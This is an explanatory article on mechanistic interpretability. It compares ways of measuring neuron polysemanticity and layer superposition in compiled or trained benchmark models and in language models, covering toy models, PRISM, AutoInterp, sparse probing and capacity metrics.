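# Measuring polysemanticity and superposition in benchmark models and in natural language models

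## What are polysemanticity, superposition and benchmark models?

Polysemanticity and superposition are properties of neural networks that make them hard to interpret. A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things in the input. A layer has features in superposition if it represents more properties of the input than it has dimensions. Both terms are used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behavior.

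Benchmark models are small networks that researchers build to implement a known algorithm. Researchers use them to test interpretability methods by running a method on the network and comparing the result with the known algorithm. But the networks people mostly want to understand are language models, where polysemantic neurons are common. If benchmark models lack such neurons, a method can pass the test and still fail on language models.

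### Neurons, layers and features

Most language models today are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) at each token position. This vector is called the residual stream. Each layer reads from it and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the input embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

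Two kinds of component write to the stream: attention heads, which move information between token positions, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which work on each position separately. An MLP multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by another matrix to get back to the width of the stream. The function is often the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each number the function outputs is the activation of one neuron.

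*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reserves the word "neuron" for axes that the architecture makes special, as in an MLP, where the nonlinear function acts on each axis separately. The residual stream has no such axes, because one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the weights around it to compensate, and get a network with the same outputs. So it makes little sense to ask whether axis 12 of a trained model's residual stream has a single meaning, though one can still ask whether the stream has superposition. This matters for benchmark models because one way to give them superposition is to compress the residual stream, which has no neurons in this strict sense.

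A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a curve in an image or the fact that a text is in French. Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition, but Elhage and colleagues consider three. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second counts the properties that humans understand, but a network may well use properties that nobody has noticed yet. The third counts whatever a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. This is the definition they had in mind, though they admit it is slightly circular. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, add the causal condition that turning the feature up or down should change the behaviour associated with it. Any count of features, and therefore any measurement of superposition, depends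 on the definition used.

Most work also assumes that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, the space of all vectors a layer can produce. The activation vector is then approximately a sum of feature directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present, and one reads a feature by measuring how far the vector extends along that feature's direction. There are counterexamples, such as language models that appear to represent the days of the week as a circle in a plane. Barez and colleagues treat the assumption as an approximation that holds in some settings, and most metrics for superposition use it the same way.

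### Polysemanticity is not superposition

*From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on deep learning theory, describes a typical polysemantic neuron, which fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition than firing for several things. The neuron's activation must be large for two distinct concepts, and intervening on those activations must affect the behaviour tied to both. A monosemantic neuron responds to one feature. If all neurons were monosemantic, one could hope to label them one by one and read the network's algorithm off the connections between them.

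Superposition is a property of a whole layer. A space of 100 dimensions has room for at most 100 mutually perpendicular directions, so a layer of that width that represents 101 features must let some of their directions overlap. Overlap causes interference, which means that a readout along one feature's direction also picks up some of any overlapping feature that is present. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts features as being in superposition only if their directions overlap and a single decoder can recover the value of every feature to a stated accuracy. The recovery condition is needed because fifty directions can overlap in a plane without the plane storing fifty usable values. Both conditions can hold for a handful of features in a wide layer, so showing that a layer has more features than dimensions, which is what people usually mean by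 superposition, also requires counting the features.

Polysemanticity and superposition are easy to confuse, but an example from Shi and colleagues shows the difference. A layer has two neurons and two features, say "the text is in French" and "the text mentions a dog". At first each feature has its own neuron, so French alone gives the activations (1, 0) and a dog alone gives (0, 1). Rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees changes the activations to (0.71, 0.71) for French alone and (−0.71, 0.71) for a dog alone.

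Both neurons now respond to both features. The first neuron's activation goes up for French and down for a dog, while the second has the same value for both, so the second neuron's activation alone doesn't show which feature is present. Someone who inspected the neurons one at a time would call both polysemantic. But the two feature directions are still at right angles, so they don't interfere. We can read "French" by multiplying each activation by 0.71 and adding the results, which gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for French text and −0.5 + 0.5 = 0 for a dog. Rotating back restores the original layer exactly. The layer has two dimensions for its two features, so nothing is in superposition.

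The nonlinear function in an MLP encourages features to line up with neurons but does not guarantee it. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues showing that neurons can be polysemantic even when a network has enough of them to give every feature its own. Random initial weights can put several features close to the same neuron, and noise, or a training penalty that favours sparse activations, can then keep them there. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes this polysemanticity as stable under training but not required for performance.

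If a layer is in superposition, meaning it represents more features than it has neurons, some of its neurons must serve several features. But finding polysemantic neurons does not establish superposition. A benchmark model could therefore match a language model on one property and differ from it on the other, and a single metric would not reveal the difference.

### Why overlap can be worth its cost

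The superposition hypothesis is the claim that trained networks represent more features than they have dimensions, and that this is why so many of their neurons are polysemantic. A space with *n* dimensions holds only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*, so there is room for the extra features. Interference between them stays tolerable if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Two features can interfere only when at least one is present, and the worst interference requires both.

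Shi and colleagues consider the smallest possible case, two features in a single dimension. Suppose French and dogs each appear in 1% of inputs, independently of each other. The layer stores French as +1 and a dog as −1. One ReLU reads French from the positive part of the number, and another reads dogs from the same number with its sign flipped. This works unless both features are present, which happens on one input in 10,000. They then cancel to 0, as if neither were present. If the layer instead represents only French, it fails on the one input in 100 that contains a dog. The advantage of sharing shrinks as the features become more common, and disappears once each is present half the time.

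The nonlinear readout is necessary here because the best linear readout of that one number explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. Whether a layer "contains" a feature therefore depends partly on which readouts are allowed, so two researchers using different decoders can report different amounts of superposition in the same layer.

Networks can learn such arrangements through training alone. Elhage and colleagues trained small ReLU networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were always present, the network represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged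 as a pentagon.

Those inputs were synthetic, and their features were independent. Real features are correlated. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) argues that interference between correlated features can add to the signal instead of corrupting it, and that this tends to happen in networks with a tight bottleneck or a training penalty on large weights.

Barez and colleagues point out that superposition remains a hypothesis in large language models, and that polysemantic neurons alone do not show it. The competing explanations for these neurons, such as rotated features and accidents of training, may all contribute, and Shi and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much each does in a trained model. The evidence for superposition comes largely from toy models and from the success of tools that assume it.

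The main such tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which estimates features that nobody has listed in advance. It is a small network that researchers train on activations from one place in the model under study. Its encoder turns each activation vector into a list of numbers called latents, often four to sixteen times as long as the vector. Its decoder rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of learned directions, one for each latent. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and keeps the number of nonzero latents low, so only a few directions contribute to the reconstruction for any one token. Researchers treat each latent as an estimate of a feature.

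It is hard to tell from an SAE's reconstruction how well its latents estimate the true directions. Shi and colleagues report an experiment in which Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, generated activations from them, and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents. Two common SAE designs accounted for about two thirds of the variance in the activations, but only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a close match among the latents. Another design recovered 99.9% of the directions in the same setting. Korznikov and colleagues could count the matches only because they had generated the directions themselves.

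### Networks with a known algorithm

Researchers who look for circuits have the same difficulty. A circuit is the set of components and connections that carries out a particular computation. The usual evidence for one is causal. Researchers change an internal activation and check whether the circuit correctly predicts the change in output. But several competing ways of doing this give different results. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) note in *InterpBench* that checking whether a procedure can distinguish true circuits from false ones requires knowing the true circuits, and nobody knows them for the models of interest. Circuits worked out by hand take a lot of work to produce and may be incomplete. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, compare the situation to inventing a microscope lens without being able to point it at a familiar shape.

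Researchers can build a model with a known circuit by compiling the circuit into its weights or by training the model to follow it. Lindner and colleagues' compiler, Tracr, turns short programs in a language called RASP into the weights of a transformer. Gupta and colleagues use Strict Interchange Intervention Training (SIIT), which trains an ordinary network to follow a given circuit. Their InterpBench collection holds 86 networks of this kind.

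Tracr compiles programs into models that look very little like trained networks. It reserves a separate, perpendicular part of the residual stream for every variable in the program. Gupta and colleagues observe that most of the weights and activations are zero and that no features are in superposition. They call this a concrete threat to the validity of any evaluation on such models.

For example, a method that explains a network by labeling each axis works on a compiled model, where each axis carries one variable. It fails on the rotated two-neuron layer, even though the rotation loses no information. A method that searches for perpendicular directions would handle the rotation, but it would fail once features outnumber dimensions, because it can't return more directions than the space has dimensions. Both methods succeed on a clean test network, so testing there can't distinguish them from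 a method that can handle superposition. Interventions have the same problem, because setting one neuron to zero removes one variable in a clean network but damages several in a polysemantic one.

Some evidence suggests that the choice of test network affects how circuit-finding methods compare. Earlier comparisons of two such methods, ACDC and Subnetwork Probing, used a handful of tasks, some of them compiled with Tracr, and found no significant difference. On 16 of the InterpBench networks, Gupta and colleagues found ACDC clearly better (*p* ≈ 0.0004). Superposition may not be the reason, because they also noticed that gradients in their networks were unusually small, perhaps because of how long they had trained them. Small gradients could have hurt Subnetwork Probing, which relies on gradients, unlike ACDC.

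So an artificial network can make a method look worse than it is, as well as better. Lindner and colleagues ask readers to treat success on compiled models as "a minimum bar", which seems right. Gupta and colleagues go further and suggest that a method that fails on their benchmark will not be faithful on state-of-the-art language models either. That follows only if the failure isn't due to a quirk of the benchmark.

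### Two meanings of "natural"

Papers in this area often ask whether a benchmark model resembles a "natural" one, and the word covers two different comparisons.

In *InterpBench*, a natural transformer is a control that learned the same small task by ordinary training, with no circuit imposed. One of the tasks is to output at each position the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter "x". Gupta and colleagues compared the weights of three networks that do this. The SIIT network's weights had nearly the same distribution as the natural transformer's, while the Tracr network's were very different. With the architecture and the task held fixed, such a comparison isolates the effect of planting the circuit.

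The other natural model is a language model of similar size, trained to predict the next token of ordinary text. It differs from the benchmark model in its task and data as well as its training, so a gap between their measurements could have many causes. But it is much closer to the networks that interpretability methods are meant to explain. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) warns that findings on Tracr models may not generalise to "naturally-trained transformers", which could mean either kind of natural model.

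The two comparisons can easily have different results. Gupta and colleagues say that their models perform only one task each and "thus have too few features to show superposition", which is also why they did not test SAEs on them. They infer this from the number of tasks rather than measuring it, and a narrow enough layer can force even two features to share a dimension. If they are right, the same reasoning applies to the same-task control. A planted network could then match its control perfectly while both had far less superposition than any language model. Conversely, a benchmark model deliberately filled with polysemantic neurons would differ noticeably from its control but might be closer to a language model as a result.

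## How is a single neuron's polysemanticity measured?

Either comparison needs a measure of how polysemantic a neuron is, and researchers have not agreed on one. Nobody has a full list of a language model's features, so researchers cannot simply count the ones a neuron responds to. The usual metrics instead rely on proxies, such as the inputs that activate the neuron most, a written description of those inputs, or labels that the researcher supplies. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) points out that their results depend on the input distribution, the evaluation procedure and how finely one divides meanings. In a planted-circuit network, the researcher chose the variables and can count them directly.

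### Clustering a neuron's strongest examples

The simplest way to find out what a neuron responds to is to run a lot of text through the model and read the excerpts that activate the neuron most. The neuron looks monosemantic if all of the excerpts contain dates, and polysemantic if half contain dates and half contain recipes. Several metrics automate this classification.

One measure is PRISM, which Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*. It first samples 1,000 text excerpts from the 1% with the highest mean activation, which gives a more varied set than taking only the few highest. A sentence encoder turns each excerpt into a vector that reflects its meaning, and the k-means algorithm groups the vectors into five clusters. A language model then reads the 20 excerpts in each cluster that activate the neuron most, with the highest-activating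 tokens in brackets, and writes a short label for the cluster. Finally, PRISM encodes the five labels as vectors and averages the cosine similarity of all ten pairs. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, so a low average means the labels differ in meaning, which suggests that the neuron is polysemantic.

Every neuron gets five clusters, however many meanings it has, so the score depends entirely on the labels. In an idealized case, two labels have similarity 1 if they describe the same meaning and 0 if they don't. A neuron with two meanings then scores 0.4 if its clusters split three to two, because four of the ten pairs of labels match, and 0.6 if they split four to one. A rare second meaning may not get a cluster, in which case the neuron scores 1.

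The labels can also be wrong. Kopf and colleagues tested theirs by having a language model write texts to fit each label, then measuring the probability that such a text activates the neuron more than a random text does. A useless label scores 0.5. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, the average was 0.52, and a neuron's five labels were often about as dissimilar as labels picked at random. Dissimilar labels could mean that a neuron is very polysemantic or that the labels failed to describe it. One author also rated six sets of clusters by hand, and the ratings agreed closely with the automatic scores, but six is a very small sample.

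Another weakness of clustering algorithms is that they return clusters even when the data contain none. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) addresses this for image networks by comparing each part of its score with the values expected from randomized data.

*Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (Foote, 2024) uses neither a sentence encoder nor labels. Foote multiplies each of the neuron's weights by the matching entry of the incoming vector and uses the list of products, before they are summed, to represent the example. Two examples that activate the neuron for the same reason should have similar lists. The method merges similar examples into clusters and stops when the clusters are too far apart, so the number of clusters varies from neuron to neuron and can serve as a measure of polysemanticity.

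All of these scores depend on which examples are used. Foote found a neuron in GPT-2 small whose main behaviour outnumbered a second one by almost 50 to 1, so a reader of the top few dozen examples could easily miss the second. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron whose top examples are even more misleading. It fires for a huge variety of unrelated phrases, including "prime factors", but in a run over 10 billion tokens, 16 of its top 20 examples were the letters "he" in German words starting with "Schönhe".

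Strong examples also look more alike than weak ones. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) reports this for SAE latents. In its task, a judge picks the odd one out from a set of examples, and guessing succeeds 20% of the time. Accuracy was up to 20% higher on the strongest tenth of activations than on the weakest. Clustering can also overstate polysemanticity, since a neuron that fires for river banks and bank loans may just be responding to the word "bank" itself. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) measured this confound in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*.

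### AutoInterp: predicting activity from a description

An AutoInterp score measures how well a short description predicts when a neuron is active. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) used a typical version in *Sparse Transformer*. They picked 100 neurons at random and had GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, describe each neuron from the contexts that activate it most. GPT-4o-mini then used only that description to predict whether each of 20 new examples activated the neuron. The researchers drew ten examples that did, with probability proportional to activation strength, and ten that did not. The score is the share of correct answers, averaged over neurons, and guessing gives 0.5. Neurons scored 0.605 in an ordinary small language model and 0.866 in a model that lets only eight neurons per layer fire at a time.

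*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of treating a description as a yes/no classifier. Previously, the standard method was to have a language model predict the strength of activation at every token. Paulo and colleagues reasoned that a typical SAE latent is inactive on almost all text, so knowing when it is active captures most of what there is to predict.

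The score measures how easy a neuron is to describe, so a low score doesn't by itself show that the neuron is polysemantic. Suppose a neuron fires equally often for dates and for recipes, but the description mentions only dates. The judge gets five of the ten active examples right and all ten silent ones, so the neuron scores 0.75. With the description "dates or recipes" it scores 1, though it is just as polysemantic. If the neuron instead fires 50 times as often for dates as for recipes, it scores about 0.99 even when the description leaves out recipes.

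A neuron with a single role can also score badly. Paulo and colleagues found an SAE latent that causes the model to write words associated with reputation. No simple description covers the inputs that activate it, and it scored only 0.6.

The score also depends on the test set. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, uses 14 sequences per latent, 10 random and 4 from the latent's active examples. If none of the random sequences activates the latent, a judge that always answers "silent" gets 71% right. A judge can therefore score about 0.7 without reading the sequences, whereas in the balanced version that score is well above chance.

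Even in a balanced test, 0.5 is the right baseline only if the examples themselves don't reveal the answer. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined a variant called fuzzing, in which some tokens are marked and the judge decides whether they fit the description. In one public collection of GPT-2 results, inactive examples had 3.6 marks on average and active ones had 1.9. A rule that only counted marks, and knew how many an inactive example gets, reached an accuracy of 0.969, while the language models that had read the descriptions reached 0.838. Tests with unmarked examples lack this particular cue. In any version, a useful check is to shuffle the descriptions among neurons and confirm that the score falls to what a rule that ignores the descriptions can achieve.

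### Sparse probing

Sparse probing starts from a feature and looks for the neurons that represent it. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to predict a label, such as whether the text is in French. Gurnee and colleagues allowed each probe at most *k* neurons and lowered *k* from 256 to 1. If the probe still works at *k* = 1, one neuron is enough to detect the feature, but if it needs ten, the feature probably spans several neurons.

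Choosing the neurons is the hard part, because a layer of 3,000 neurons has about 4.5 billion subsets of three, too many to try in practice. Gurnee and colleagues first shortlisted the neurons whose average activation differed most between inputs with and without the feature. For small *k* they then used an optimization algorithm that provably finds the best subset. For larger *k* they trained a probe, kept the neurons with the largest weights, and repeated this with fewer neurons each time.

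The probes were judged by their precision (the share of flagged inputs that have the feature) and recall (the share of inputs with the feature that the probe flags). The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). High recall with low precision at *k* = 1 means the neuron fires when the feature is present but also at other times. The neuron may be polysemantic, or it may represent something broader than the label, such as all Romance languages instead of just French.

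If detecting a feature takes several neurons, those neurons could also be either polysemantic or monosemantic. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons that each respond to many unrelated phrases, but whose summed activation separates "social security" almost perfectly from everything else they observed, which looks like superposition. A label such as "living female soccer player" would also need three neurons if the model had one each for being alive, being female and soccer, but all three could be monosemantic.

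A probe also cannot detect features that nobody labelled. One neuron detected the titles of arXiv papers with an F1 above 0.95, but by raw count, titles made up less than half of its activations, and the rest were section headings. The F1 was high anyway because section headings are rare among randomly chosen non-title tokens. Gurnee and colleagues thought that some of their neurons, including one for French, were monosemantic, but they stressed how hard it is to rule out a very rare second feature.

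*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) uses labels more crudely. For each class in a dataset, it lists the 30% of neurons that respond most, and it calls a neuron polysemantic if it is on more than one list. On IMDB film reviews, labelled positive or negative, the two lists of GPT-2 neurons overlapped by over 60%. Two random lists of that length would overlap by 30% on average. A neuron that responded only to film vocabulary could also be on both lists, since both classes consist of film reviews.

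### Counting known variables

In a planted-circuit network, the variables in the known algorithm serve as the labels. For example, one network outputs the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". Its algorithm uses two variables at each position, whether the current token is "x" and the fraction itself. To count how many of them drive a neuron, one can change each variable while holding the other fixed and check whether the neuron's activation changes. The sequences "a x a x" and "x x a a" both have a fraction of one half at the fourth position, but only the first ends in "x". Holding the other variable fixed matters because the two are correlated, so a neuron that responds only to the fraction will also tend to have a higher activation when the current token is "x".

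With five possible tokens and sequences of five tokens, there are only 3,125 inputs, so one can check them all without missing any rare responses.

In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) use a graded score that, unlike a plain count, distinguishes tiny responses from large ones. They trained MLPs on inputs from 25 known clusters, each with its own rule for the output. For a neuron whose weights align with cluster *c*, the score is its mean squared activation on inputs from *c*, divided by the sum of its mean squared activations on all 25 clusters. A neuron that fires only for its own cluster scores 1, and one that fires equally for all of them scores 1/25. The formula suits clusters because each input belongs to only one. An algorithm's variables are present together, so a planted-circuit version would have to divide the neuron's variance among them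 instead.

The average in the ReLU network was 0.654, but it covered only neurons whose weights pointed almost entirely at one cluster, which were 16% of the active ones. In a network with GELU, a smoother activation function similar to ReLU, 78% of the active neurons had such weights, but only 46% of those got most of their activation energy from that cluster. Reading a neuron's variables off its weights can therefore make it look more monosemantic than its activations show.

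Counting the known variables a neuron responds to misses any variable that researchers didn't list. For example, a network trained to follow a circuit may also learn to represent token positions. A neuron that responds to both the fraction and position would then count as monosemantic unless researchers had listed position.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

As the rotated two-neuron layer showed, even a perfect neuron-level score would not establish superposition. Training can also produce polysemantic neurons without it.

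One cause of polysemanticity is chance in the random initial weights, as mentioned earlier. Lecomte and colleagues call this incidental polysemanticity in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* In a layer of *m* neurons, two features start out closest to the same neuron with probability 1/*m*. A layer of 4,096 neurons with 256 features should therefore have about 8 such pairs (256 × 255 / 2 / 4,096), even though it has 16 neurons for every feature. If the two features push the neuron in opposite directions and never occur together, a ReLU readout can separate them, so training does little to move either one. Shi and colleagues describe this mechanism as established in stylized settings and observed in trained models.

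Redundancy is another cause of polysemanticity. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random fraction of a layer's neurons at each step. In *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, Marshall and Kirchner (2024) worked out that without redundancy, dropout at rate *D* destroys a fraction *D* of the information at every layer, so only (1 − *D*)^*N* survives *N* layers. With *D* = 0.2 and five layers, that is 33%. A redundant code can repair the damage along the way, so that about 80% survives however deep the network is. Dropout therefore favors spreading each feature over several neurons. Each neuron then helps represent several features, so polysemanticity should rise even if the number of features does not.

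In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) tested how dropout affects the number of features. They trained small networks on multi-task sparse parity, with three tasks that each required deciding whether four bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The hidden layers had 16 to 128 neurons, and dropout rates ranged from 0 to 0.9. The number of effective features, an SAE-based estimate of how many features a layer represents, fell steadily as dropout increased, by up to 50%. This is contrary to what one might expect, which is that all the sharing would show up as more superposition. The drop was sharpest in narrow networks.

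Bereska and colleagues suggest that redundant copies use up capacity, so the network drops its less essential features. The result in narrow networks fits this explanation, since those networks have the least room for copies. But Bereska and colleagues inferred the redundancy instead of measuring it. Accuracy also fell along with the feature count, so part of the drop in features may reflect networks that had learned the task less well. The experiment is still a good reason not to use polysemanticity as a stand-in for superposition, because the same change in training could plausibly raise one and lower the other.

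### Which metrics work on a five-token vocabulary?

Some of these metrics can't be used on the many benchmark models that take sequences of a few symbols as input. PRISM needs natural text because its sentence encoder is trained to represent the meaning of sentences, and strings like "a x b x c" have none. Kopf and colleagues also note that their written labels may fail to capture algorithmic concepts.

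AutoInterp will run on these strings because a language model can read them, but the scores would not be comparable with scores on ordinary text. If a neuron fires when more than half of the tokens so far are "x", the judge has to count tokens, and a low score may only mean that it miscounted. Because there are so few possible inputs, the held-out examples will also closely resemble the ones used to write the description.

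Foote's clustering uses only the network's own vectors and weights, so it works on any MLP, but the distance at which it stops merging clusters was chosen for GPT-2 small. Counting known variables works best of all on a tiny vocabulary, but it has no equivalent for a language model because there is no list of the model's variables.

Sparse probing works unchanged on both kinds of network, and in benchmark models the planted algorithm provides the labels without separate labelling. However, F1 depends on how common the feature is. A probe that always answers "yes" has an F1 of 0.67 for a feature present in half of all inputs, which is normal in a toy task, but only 0.02 for one present in 1% of them. Before comparing probes across the two kinds of network, one has to choose features that are equally common or resample the inputs until they are.

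## How is superposition measured when the true features are known?

Superposition is a property of feature directions, so measuring it requires a list of a layer's features and the direction of each one. The toy model that Elhage and colleagues introduced provides both, because researchers generate the features and can read their directions off the weights. Work on this model produced several metrics that apply to any network whose feature directions are known.

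### The toy model

The model compresses a list of *M* feature values, *f*, into a vector *x* with only *N* dimensions, and then tries to rebuild the list:

x = Wf

f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b) = ReLU(WᵀWf + b)

The matrix W has *N* rows and *M* columns, and column Wᵢ is the direction of feature *i*. To read feature *i* back, the model takes the dot product of *x* with Wᵢ, adds a bias bᵢ and applies the ReLU. Because the model uses the same Wᵢ to write and read the feature, the feature's direction is unambiguous.

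Two parameters describe the features. Sparsity, *S*, is the probability that a feature is absent. An absent feature has a value of 0, and a present one has a random value between 0 and 1. Importance, Iᵢ, is the weight of feature *i* in the training loss, which averages Σᵢ Iᵢ(fᵢ − f′ᵢ)² over inputs. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues compressed 20 features into 5 dimensions and made each feature 30% less important than the one before it.

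The matrix WᵀW shows how the trained model represents its features. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the dot product Wᵢ·Wⱼ, the amount that one unit of feature *j* adds to the readout of feature *i* before the bias and the ReLU. The diagonal entries are the squared lengths of the feature directions, which are close to 1 for features that the model represents and close to 0 for features that it drops. The off-diagonal entries are the interference between different features.

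When the 20 features were always present, WᵀW had ones in the first five diagonal positions and zeros everywhere else, because the model represented only the five most important features. It used the bias to output the average value of each of the others. When the features were sparser, more diagonal entries became nonzero, and so did some off-diagonal entries.

Elhage and colleagues also give a formal test, in which a representation has superposition if WᵀW has no inverse. The test works only after the dropped features are removed, because a matrix with a row of zeros never has an inverse.

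### Five features in a plane

A regular pentagon is a convenient example for comparing metrics. Suppose five features have directions of length 1 in a plane, spaced 72 degrees apart. The first row of WᵀW is then (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31), since cos 72° = 0.31 and cos 144° = −0.81. The other rows are cyclic shifts of the first.

If only feature 1 is present, with value 1, the five readouts before the bias are the numbers in that row. The ReLU sets the two negative readouts to zero, and a bias of −0.31 would remove the other two errors. If features 1 and 3 are both present, the readouts are 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5 and −0.5, and the largest belongs to feature 2, which is absent.

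### Counting features by length

The simplest metric adds up the squared lengths of all the feature directions. This equals the squared Frobenius norm ‖W‖²_F, which is the sum of the squares of all the entries of W. If represented features have length 1 and dropped ones have length 0, it is the number of represented features, and dividing by *N* gives features per dimension. For the pentagon this is 5/2 = 2.5.

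Elhage and colleagues plotted the inverse, dimensions per feature, for models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. As the features became sparser, the curve flattened at 1 and again at 1/2, where the features had paired up in opposite directions. Bereska and colleagues inverted this ratio to get features per dimension, which they used as a baseline for their own measure, and pointed out that it depends on the scale of the weights. Doubling every entry of W quadruples the score without adding a feature.

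Trained models use directions longer than 1. In the pentagon, a negative bias that removes the 0.31 errors also lowers the readout of the feature that is present, and longer directions compensate. A squared length of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45 would make the readouts exactly right whenever one feature is present at full strength. The norm per width would then be 3.6, although there are only 2.5 features per dimension. The discrepancy was much larger in a 20-dimensional model that Bal (2026) trained on 160 features in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*. The average squared length was about 1.40, so the norm per width was 11.2, although there were only 8 features per dimension.

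The participation ratio avoids this problem. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) count represented features as (Σᵢ‖Wᵢ‖²)² / Σᵢ‖Wᵢ‖⁴. If *k* directions have the same nonzero length and the rest have length 0, the result is *k* whatever that length is, so the pentagon always scores 5. If the *k* lengths are unequal, the result is less than *k*. For example, two features with squared lengths of 1 and 0.5 count as 1.8.

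Guo and colleagues needed such a count because their toy models often dropped some features even though all the features were equally important and equally common. They trained the models on 10,000 features, with 50 present on average. In narrow models, the features split into a group with substantial lengths and a group with lengths near zero. The first group always contained more features than the model had dimensions, and it grew as the models got wider until it included every feature.

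Neither count uses the angles between directions, so five identical directions in a plane have the same count as the pentagon, 2.5 features per dimension, even though no decoder could distinguish the five features.

### Dimensionality and capacity

Elhage and colleagues' second metric does use the angles. It gives each feature a fraction of a dimension, which they call its dimensionality:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

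Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features, including *i* itself. The numerator measures how strongly the layer represents the feature, and the denominator measures how much all the features together extend along its direction. A feature perpendicular to all others has a dimensionality of 1. In the pentagon, the denominator is 1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81² = 2.5, so each feature has a dimensionality of 0.4. With the five identical directions, each feature has a dimensionality of 0.2.

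Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of a feature as

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The capacity equals Dᵢ. Multiplying the top and bottom of Dᵢ by ‖Wᵢ‖² turns the numerator into ‖Wᵢ‖⁴, which is (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)², and each term of the denominator into (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)². Shi and colleagues give the same derivation. Both formulas become 0/0 when Wᵢ has length 0, and Scherlis and colleagues set the capacity to 0 in that case.

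Capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions, *N*. Let G = WᵀW, let eᵢ be the vector with a 1 in position *i* and zeros elsewhere, and let P be the orthogonal projection matrix onto the span of G's columns. Then Gᵢᵢ is the dot product of Peᵢ and Geᵢ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, Gᵢᵢ² is at most ‖Peᵢ‖² × ‖Geᵢ‖² = Pᵢᵢ × Σⱼ Gᵢⱼ². Dividing by the sum shows that Cᵢ is at most Pᵢᵢ. The diagonal entries of P add up to the dimension of the space it projects onto, which is at most *N*.

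The pentagon reaches this limit, since 5 × 0.4 = 2, and trained toy models usually come close to it. *Spectral Superposition* reports a sweep of 3,200 models with 1,024 features and between 16 and 512 dimensions, in which total capacity was approximately equal to the width. But a layer with *N* perpendicular features also has a total capacity of *N*, so the total has to be compared with the number of represented features to measure superposition. In a replication in *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), total capacity reached the width in models with 5 dimensions and in models with 20. The 5-dimensional models represented 16 or 17 features and the 20-dimensional models 41 to 46, so the smaller models had more features per dimension.

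The individual values are more informative than the total. In Elhage and colleagues' models with 400 features, the values clustered at a few fractions, each matching a shape: 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/3 for triangles, 3/4 for tetrahedra and 2/5 for pentagons. Seven features in three dimensions could each have 3/7 of a dimension, but the models combined a pentagon with an opposite pair, which gave five features 2/5 and two features 1/2, a difference that an average over all seven would hide.

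Scherlis and colleagues show that if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the capacity Cᵢ is also the squared correlation between feature *i* and its readout before the bias and the ReLU. This linear readout therefore explains 40% of each feature's variance in the pentagon, and 50% for two opposite features on one axis, such as French and dogs in the earlier example. With the ReLU, the readout can be much more accurate when features are rare, so the model can recover a feature well even if its capacity is low.

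A low capacity doesn't always indicate superposition either. Suppose 80 equally important features are always present and the layer has 20 dimensions. The best linear solution keeps 20 combinations of the features and discards three quarters of the variance. The squared lengths add up to 20, so the norm per width is 1 and the average capacity is 0.25. But the layer doesn't hold enough information to recover the features accurately, so it fails the recovery condition in Shi and colleagues' definition of superposition.

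The same case shows why Ŵᵢ in the formula has to be a unit vector. Bal's version uses Wᵢ instead, which divides each score by the feature's squared length. With 80 features that were always present and 20 dimensions, every feature in Bal's models scored above 0.9, and Bal classified all 80 as having a dimension of their own. If those scores were capacities, they would add up to more than 72, but the limit is 20.

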